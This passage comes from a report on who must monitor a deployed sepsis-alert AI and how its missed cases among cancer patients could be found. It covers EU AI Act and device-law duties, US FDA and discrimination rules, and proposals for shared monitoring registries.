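Published figures for the cost of a local validation are hard to find. Much of the cost is probably staff time, because someone has to decide which patients had sepsis. If a reviewer needs 15 minutes per admission, reading the records of all 2,000 adults admitted to one of the ten hospitals in a year would take 500 hours, about a quarter of one person's full-time work for a year.

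Reading only a sample of patient records saves limited work, because the sample must be large to give a useful estimate of the alert's sensitivity. In an ordinary year the alert flags about 350 patients, 80 of whom have sepsis, and misses 20 septic patients among the other 1,650. A random sample of 200 of those 1,650 would contain two or three missed cases, which is too few.

Software can do some of the record review. At the University of California San Diego, a language model reviews records for Medicare's sepsis quality measure, a task that takes people 63 steps per patient. Noori and colleagues found that repeated runs on the same question agreed 95% of the time on average, but only 88% on whether the patient had severe sepsis. Repeated runs can also agree on a wrong answer, so a hospital would still have to check a sample by hand.

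#### What the company could have asked for

The company could have noticed how badly the alert performed on cancer patients with little help and without seeing any patient's record. Each hospital would have had to send it four numbers every three months: how many septic patients had cancer, how many did not, and how many of each the alert had flagged. The hospitals would also have had to define sepsis in the same way and look for cases the alert had missed. The nine general hospitals see 27 septic cancer patients a year and the centre sees about 90, so the first set of reports would probably have exposed the weakness. A company that never asks for these counts therefore has a poor excuse for not knowing about such a weakness. A small hospital has too few cases to do much more than send its counts.

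## Who is required to monitor a system after it is deployed

The sepsis company could have found its alert's weakness by asking each hospital for four numbers every three months. Whether the company had to ask, and whether the hospitals had to answer, depends on where the hospitals are. European medical device law requires developers to monitor their products after sale, and the EU's AI Act will give hospitals duties of their own from August 2028. In the United States, the requirements depend largely on whether a program counts as a medical device.

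### What the AI Act requires of developers

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, has its most detailed rules for "high-risk" systems. According to OpenRegulatory's *MDCG 2025-6* (2026), a guide to the official advice on medical AI, these systems include most AI devices that must be checked by a notified body, an independent organisation that assesses products for European approval. A sepsis alert would almost certainly count as high-risk.

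Article 10 of the EU AI Act requires a developer's training and test data to be "sufficiently representative" of the people the system is intended to be used on. The data must also take account of the geographical, contextual, behavioural or functional setting, but only "to the extent required by the intended purpose". This is close to the intended-use standard. For example, a company that sells an alert for adult inpatients needs data on adult inpatients, including those with cancer.

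However, the article sets no minimum number of patients. The company's test could include only 30 septic patients with cancer among 1,000 and still comply, if 3% fairly reflects ordinary hospitals.

Article 13 may be more useful to the cancer centre. It requires instructions that state the accuracy a buyer can expect and any known or foreseeable circumstances that may affect it. Developers have to give results for particular groups only "when appropriate", and the company might argue that separate results for cancer patients were not appropriate. But it knew that the alert had missed half of these patients, so use at a cancer hospital was a known circumstance that would affect accuracy. A company that had never checked could say it didn't know, but it would then have to explain why it had not foreseen that chemotherapy changes white-cell counts.

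Article 72 requires the developer to collect and analyse data on the system's performance after the sale, throughout the system's lifetime. The purpose, according to Recital 155, is to let developers learn from experience and correct problems in time. The data "may be provided by deployers" or come from other sources. The article does not require hospitals to hand over patients' outcomes, or developers to analyse each hospital separately. A company could therefore monitor its alert, report a steady 77% across ten hospitals, and believe it had complied.

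The Commission has until 2 September 2027 to publish guidance on monitoring plans, including an optional template for developers. A line in that template for results by site would greatly help hospitals with unusual patient populations.

Privacy law can also make it harder to check particular groups, because data on health, ethnicity and similar traits have special protection. An article added to the Act in 2026 lets developers and deployers use such data to detect and correct bias when no other data would be enough. They must delete the data afterwards and may not share them with anyone else. The company could rely on this article to check its own test records, but not to gather patients' records from ten hospitals. Another advantage of asking for counts is that totals such as "90 septic patients with cancer, 45 flagged" are usually not personal data. Developers of high-risk systems must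 look for biases likely to affect health, while hospitals may do so but don't have to.

### What the AI Act requires of hospitals

Article 26 of the EU AI Act requires a hospital to follow the system's instructions, put competent people in charge of oversight, monitor the system "on the basis of the instructions for use" and keep its automatic logs for at least six months. If the hospital has reason to think that the system is a risk to health even when staff use it as instructed, it must tell the developer and the authorities and stop using the system.

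The hospital must also tell the developer immediately about any serious incident. In draft guidance from September 2025, the Commission interpreted "immediately" as within 24 hours, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2025). If the developer does not answer within that time, the hospital takes over the developer's reporting duties, as another law firm, Freshfields, explains.

Article 26 does not require a hospital to test the system on its own patients before switching it on. The hospital's duties after that depend on the developer's instructions, which gives the developer considerable influence over how closely its customers examine its product. If the instructions require only a check that the software is running, a hospital can comply without ever learning how many septic patients the alert misses. If they require a quarterly count of missed cases, the hospital has to make one.

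The six-month minimum for keeping logs is also too short for some purposes. A general hospital with 100 septic patients a year needs about 13 months to detect a fall in sensitivity from 80% to 70%. If it deleted each log after six months, it would have lost more than half of the evidence by then. The article also requires a period "appropriate to the intended purpose", so a careful hospital would keep its logs longer.

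A hospital must also make sure that the input data it controls are relevant and sufficiently representative for the system's intended purpose, a duty that is harder to interpret. It makes sense for a hospital that enters blood counts late or in the wrong units. A literal reading might also put the cancer centre at fault, because its patients are not representative of adult inpatients in general. That would be odd, since the company sold the alert to a cancer centre and the centre has to treat whoever arrives. The Commission is due to write guidelines on this article, which may settle the point.

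A hospital that substantially modifies a high-risk system can become its legal provider and take on a developer's duties. Under the amended Article 25, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the original developer must then disclose known limitations and failure modes and give the new provider technical access for testing. A customer that has not become the provider has no such right to access, although it may need to test the system just as much.

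### The delay to August 2028

Few of these duties apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July, postponed the rules for high-risk AI because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The rules for AI in regulated products, including medical devices, now start on 2 August 2028, a year later than planned. The rules for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as some used in hiring, start on 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026.

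The regulation did not postpone the chapter that contains Article 72. But the article covers only high-risk systems, and the rule that classifies medical devices as high-risk starts in August 2028, so the article should have little effect on them before then.

In December 2025 the Commission proposed exempting medical devices from most of the AI Act, but the Council and the European Parliament rejected the idea in their agreement of May 2026, according to the law firm Gleiss Lutz. Developers will therefore have to comply with both the Act and device law. To reduce duplication, the Commission can limit AI Act duties where device law protects people equally well, and it has until 2 August 2027 to specify which ones. Until it does, it is unclear how much of Articles 10 and 13 will apply to a sepsis alert. The Commission's power does not extend to the hospital's duties under Article 26.

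The Act will not apply to systems already on the market before the start date, or to the hospitals that use them, unless their design changes significantly after that date. Under the regulation's recitals, one unit on the market before the start date is enough to exempt later units of the same design. If the company sold its alert to one hospital in July 2028, it could install unchanged copies at nine others in 2029 without any of the new duties. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless, which may cover alerts made for some public hospitals.

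The exemption is a sensible way to avoid disrupting hospitals that already depend on a product, but it may discourage repairs. A company that retrained its alert on more cancer patients might lose the exemption, while one that left the weakness alone would keep it. It is less clear whether changing only the cutoff for cancer patients would count as a significant change in design.

### Device law, which applies now

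European patients rely on the EU's Medical Device Regulation of 2017, which the AI Act will supplement from 2028. The regulation requires manufacturers to plan how they will monitor a device and to collect data on its performance for as long as people use it. They must report serious incidents to the authorities, generally within 15 days. They must also report a statistically significant rise in less serious incidents if it could change the balance of benefits and risks.

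The European Commission's draft guidance on AI incidents, *Bozza di linee guida Commissione UE 23 settembre 2025* (2025), quotes the regulation's definition of an incident, which covers more than breakdowns. It includes any "deterioration in the characteristics or performance of a device" and "any inadequacy in the information supplied by the manufacturer". Leaving out the test result for cancer patients would fit the second category much better than the alert's performance would fit the first. The company could reply that the alert had not deteriorated, since it caught half of the septic patients with cancer in the test and about half at the centre.

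According to Taylor Wessing, the AI Act will require additional reports about medical devices only for infringements of fundamental rights. Developers will normally report a missed case of sepsis through the medical device reporting system. OpenRegulatory notes that they can build the Act's monitoring into the surveillance they already do under device law if they meet both sets of requirements.

The device regulation places most monitoring duties on manufacturers. Member states must encourage doctors and patients to report incidents, but the regulation does not itself require a hospital to count the cases its software misses.

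Great Britain has separate rules, and stricter surveillance requirements for device makers took effect there in June 2025, including a 15-day limit for reporting most serious incidents. In September 2025, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency set up a national commission to advise on regulating AI in healthcare. The commission then sought evidence on several questions, including how to divide responsibility between regulators, companies, healthcare organisations and individuals.

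### The United States

American developers of medical devices must report deaths and serious injuries that a device may have contributed to, and malfunctions that could cause such harm. Hospitals must report deaths and tell the manufacturer about serious injuries. These rules cover events that someone has noticed, and they do not generally require anyone to measure whether a cleared AI device remains accurate at each hospital.

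Under Section 522 of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, the FDA may also require the manufacturer of a particular device already on sale to collect and analyse data on it. But Coleman and Pencina (2025) point out in *Targeted Postmarket Surveillance* that the agency describes this authority as limited and has acknowledged that it lacks the resources to expand such surveillance much.

The FDA's main guidance on AI devices is still a draft. Issued in January 2025, it covers the whole life of a device, from design to use (Al-Faruque, 2025, *FDA issues draft guidance on developing and managing AI-enabled devices*). The FDA had placed the final version on its second-priority "B-list" but has since moved it up for fiscal 2027. Even once final, the guidance will recommend practices to developers without binding them. In September 2025 the FDA also asked the public how to measure the performance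 of AI devices in everyday use, including how to detect drift, but a request for comment imposes no duties either.

A developer with a predetermined change control plan can quickly repair a problem it discovers. The sepsis company could include a lower cutoff for cancer patients in such a plan, but the plan would not make the company look for the problem.

#### Sepsis tools that are not reviewed as devices

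Duties to monitor medical devices do not help when nobody treats the software as a device. Epic released its sepsis model without FDA clearance, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it. The law exempts software that lets clinicians review the basis of a recommendation for themselves, which is difficult when a score combines dozens of items and clinicians must act on it within hours. In 2022 guidance, the FDA treated urgent alerts for conditions such as sepsis as devices. It authorised an AI sepsis tool, the Sepsis ImmunoScore, in April 2024. In January 2026, it revised the guidance and relaxed its approach to some other decision-support software, including programs that offer a doctor a single recommendation.

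Two sepsis alerts that do much the same job can carry different reporting duties. If a patient dies after an alert authorised as a device fails to go off, the hospital may have to file a report. If the alert is part of the record software and its maker considers it exempt, the death may never be reported to the FDA as a device problem.

#### Rules on discrimination and transparency

Other federal rules apply whether or not the software is a device. Under section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act, healthcare providers that receive federal money may not discriminate by race, sex, age, disability and similar traits. A 2024 rule applies this ban to tools that support decisions about care. From May 2025, hospitals had to make reasonable efforts to identify tools that use such traits as inputs and to reduce each tool's risk of discrimination.

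The hospital's search starts with inputs, so it can miss a tool that works badly for a group but does not use membership in that group as an input. An alert that does not use cancer diagnoses might never appear on the hospital's list, even though that omission could be why it misreads white-cell counts. Adding the diagnosis as an input might both improve the results and bring the tool under closer scrutiny, since cancer can count as a disability. Results by group would better show which tools need attention.

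Another rule required makers of federally certified health record software, from January 2025, to give users standard information about the prediction models they supplied, including results on outside data, how often anyone checked the model's validity, and how well it performed on local data. This could have made Epic's figures somewhat easier for hospitals to find. In December 2025, however, the health department proposed dropping the requirement as part of an effort to cut regulation. Developers can also disclose only what they know, and including local performance on the list does not ensure that anyone has measured it.

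The most direct guidance for hospitals is voluntary. The Joint Commission, which accredits many American hospitals, published it in September 2025 with the Coalition for Health AI, a group of health systems and technology companies. They advise hospitals to check AI tools for risk and bias, keep monitoring them, and report safety problems confidentially. If the Joint Commission made this a condition of accreditation, hospitals would have a strong reason to comply. Until then, the hospitals with the least staff can most easily skip this work.

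### How failures come to light

Reporting systems depend on someone noticing a problem, and clinicians notice some failures much more easily than others. After the intensive care unit in Bern began using BEACON, doctors complained that it raised too many alarms for newly admitted patients. Noori and colleagues checked the logs and found that 16.5% of all alarms came in the first hour after admission. These early alarms were about as common for patients who stayed stable as for those who later got worse, and the unit stopped sending them.

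Nobody at the bedside complained about the model's other fault, its low risk scores for patients without a recent blood test. When an alert wrongly fails to go off, doctors see the same thing as when a patient is at low risk. The cancer centre's alert fails mainly in this way, so its staff are less likely to report the problem than if frequent false alarms interrupted their work.

Even a filed report may not explain what went wrong. *Artificial intelligence related safety issues associated with FDA medical device reports* (Handley et al., 2024) examined 429 reports about AI devices. About a quarter described problems to which the AI may have contributed, and another third had too little information to determine whether it had.

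Recalls also give an incomplete picture. In *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, Lee and colleagues (2025) counted 182 recalls, involving 60 of 950 authorised devices. About 43% of the recalls happened within a year of authorisation, and the most common reason was errors in diagnosis or measurement. Developers therefore do find and correct faults after sale. But a recall normally covers a product or software version wherever hospitals use it, so we can learn little from the count about failures at one kind of hospital.

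Reports rarely identify a site or a group, partly because American law bars the FDA, with narrow exceptions, from disclosing which hospital filed a report. Each report also describes one event, and its writer usually cannot know whether similar patients elsewhere have had the same problem. No report contains the number of patients for whom the alert worked, which is needed to calculate a failure rate.

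A log of every prediction could supply much of the information needed for monitoring. MedLog, a format proposed by Noori and colleagues, links each prediction to a patient and, where possible, to an outcome, which is the hardest part to fill in. It also records the model's version, the user and any feedback from staff. An analyst could then count missed cases by hospital and diagnosis. Noori and colleagues found no broadly adopted standard for such records in medicine, although computer networks have long had one. To reduce the cost, MedLog allows hospitals to log only a sample in detail and to delete records on a schedule.

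### The ten hospitals under European law

Suppose all ten hospitals are in the EU and the company first sells its alert in September 2028, when both device law and the AI Act's high-risk rules apply. The cancer centre's problem could be discovered at several points.

| Stage | Who has the duty | What probably happens |
|---|---|---|
| Assessing the test data | Company, with a check by the notified body | Missed, if 3% with cancer looks like a normal mix of patients |
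| Writing the instructions | Company | Caught, if it discloses that the alert missed 15 of 30 |
| Switching the alert on | No one has to test it locally | Missed |
| Monitoring at the centre | Cancer centre | Caught within about two months, if the instructions ask for a count of missed cases |
| Reporting serious incidents | Centre and company | Easily missed, because each case looks like an expected error |
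| Reviewing results from all customers | Company | Caught in about 7 weeks by hospital, or 14 months in the combined figures |

The company's instructions offer two of the chances to protect the centre's patients. The best chance is to disclose the result there, since the company already has it and disclosure takes almost no effort. If the company leaves it out, the patients' protection depends largely on whether the instructions ask hospitals to count missed cases. A notified body that reads the instructions carefully could therefore do more good than one that only checks whether the test data look representative.

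Incident reports are a weaker safeguard. The company has said that its alert misses 20 septic patients in 100, so one missed patient does not indicate a malfunction. At that rate the centre would see fewer than two misses a month. It sees about four, but a ward with changing shifts could easily overlook the difference.

If staff reported every miss, the pattern would be clear within a year. The ten hospitals together miss 230 septic patients, and 50 of them, or 22%, are at a centre that treats only 10% of the septic patients. But an authority that receives scattered reports doesn't know either percentage, so it can't see the pattern.

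If the company had instead sold its first copy in July 2028, the hospitals would have no duties under the AI Act, and the company would have duties only under device law. It would still have to warn buyers about known risks and monitor its product. The Act would not require the centre to look for the problem, though the centre could still discover it.

### Proposals for sharing the work

Developers are the best candidates to monitor a deployed system, because only they can compare its performance across all their customers and change the model for everyone at once. They can also include the cost of monitoring in the price of each sale. But they have a commercial reason not to look too hard for failures, as the Plavix case showed, and they need data from hospitals that may not want to share it. If the law required developers to monitor only average performance, they could comply without finding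 a local failure.

Hospitals have access to patients and their outcomes, can see whether staff have become too dependent on a system, and can stop using it the same day they find a problem. But requiring every hospital to monitor the system is expensive. Reading the records of 2,000 admissions takes about 500 hours a year, so ten hospitals would need 5,000 hours, or nearly three full-time employees. A large health system could afford this more easily than a rural hospital. Each hospital would also see only its own results, and the nine general hospitals have too few cancer patients to find the weakness by themselves.

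A contract can divide the monitoring between the company and the hospitals. The company could supply the counting software, pay for some of the record review and compare the results, while each hospital checks its own cases and reports the totals. At an assumed €50 an hour, reviewing a year's admissions at the cancer centre would cost €25,000. The company could pay for that review in full and ask the general hospitals for a smaller sample. A large hospital chain could negotiate such terms, but a small hospital usually has to accept the company's standard contract. Patients have no part in these negotiations, and a confidentiality clause could prevent one cancer centre from warning another.

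Shared registries would make comparison less dependent on one company. Coleman and Pencina propose that health systems using the same AI device submit anonymised summaries to a shared registry. Software would look for hospitals with unusual results and alert the manufacturer, the participating hospitals and, where appropriate, the FDA. The agency would set broad goals and leave the daily work to hospitals and companies. Hospitals would not have to send out patients' records, and the manufacturer would not have to reveal its code.

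The two researchers expect manufacturers to join voluntarily, partly to avoid lawsuits. In American law, a device maker can sometimes defend itself by showing that it warned the doctor who chose the device, but the researchers argue that this defence will not work for complex AI whose risks doctors cannot fully assess. This is a reasonable incentive, but a company that suspects its product has a problem may prefer that nobody collect the evidence. Hospitals without spare staff are also likely to stay out, so the registry could have the best data on the hospitals that need it least.

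Coleman and Pencina suggest that a supplier of record software might run the registry. It would have the connections to do this cheaply. But Epic supplies both the record software and the sepsis model at many hospitals, so if it ran the registry, it would be comparing its own product with its rivals' products. An independent organisation would be easier to trust, though it would cost more.

They would also concentrate surveillance on devices with a real prospect of harming patients, to keep costs down. This is a good reason not to monitor every appointment scheduler as closely as a sepsis alert. The difficulty is their criterion for choosing devices, "unpredictability", by which they mean that a system may give different outputs for identical inputs. Devices without this trait would remain under ordinary safety procedures.

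Such a filter would probably leave the ten-hospital alert out of the registry. The alert gives the same patient the same score every time, at every hospital, and fails at the cancer centre because the patients there are different. Version 1 of Epic's sepsis model was also a fixed formula, and its AUROC still ranged from 0.54 to 0.72 across nine hospitals. Coleman and Pencina want to compare health systems because they recognise that local populations affect performance, but that comparison would include a fixed model only if it were in the registry.

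One of their methods has a similar limitation. For devices that adapt over time, they suggest repeating the manufacturer's original test at intervals, because the answers are already known and hospitals would have little extra work. This could reveal that an update had made a model worse. But repeating the sepsis company's test on an unchanged alert would give 80% every time, however many patients the alert missed at the cancer centre. They also allow for tests on hospitals' own data, which could find a local failure.

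A regulator could instead begin with systems whose errors can kill, then require results from the sites least like those in the developer's test. For the sepsis alert, it might ask for results from the cancer centre and two of the general hospitals instead of all ten sites, which would cut the record review from 5,000 hours to 1,500. The regulator would need to know who had been in the test and where the alert was in use. For many American products, it already has the information about who was in the test on file, but the developer may be the only one with a list of customers.
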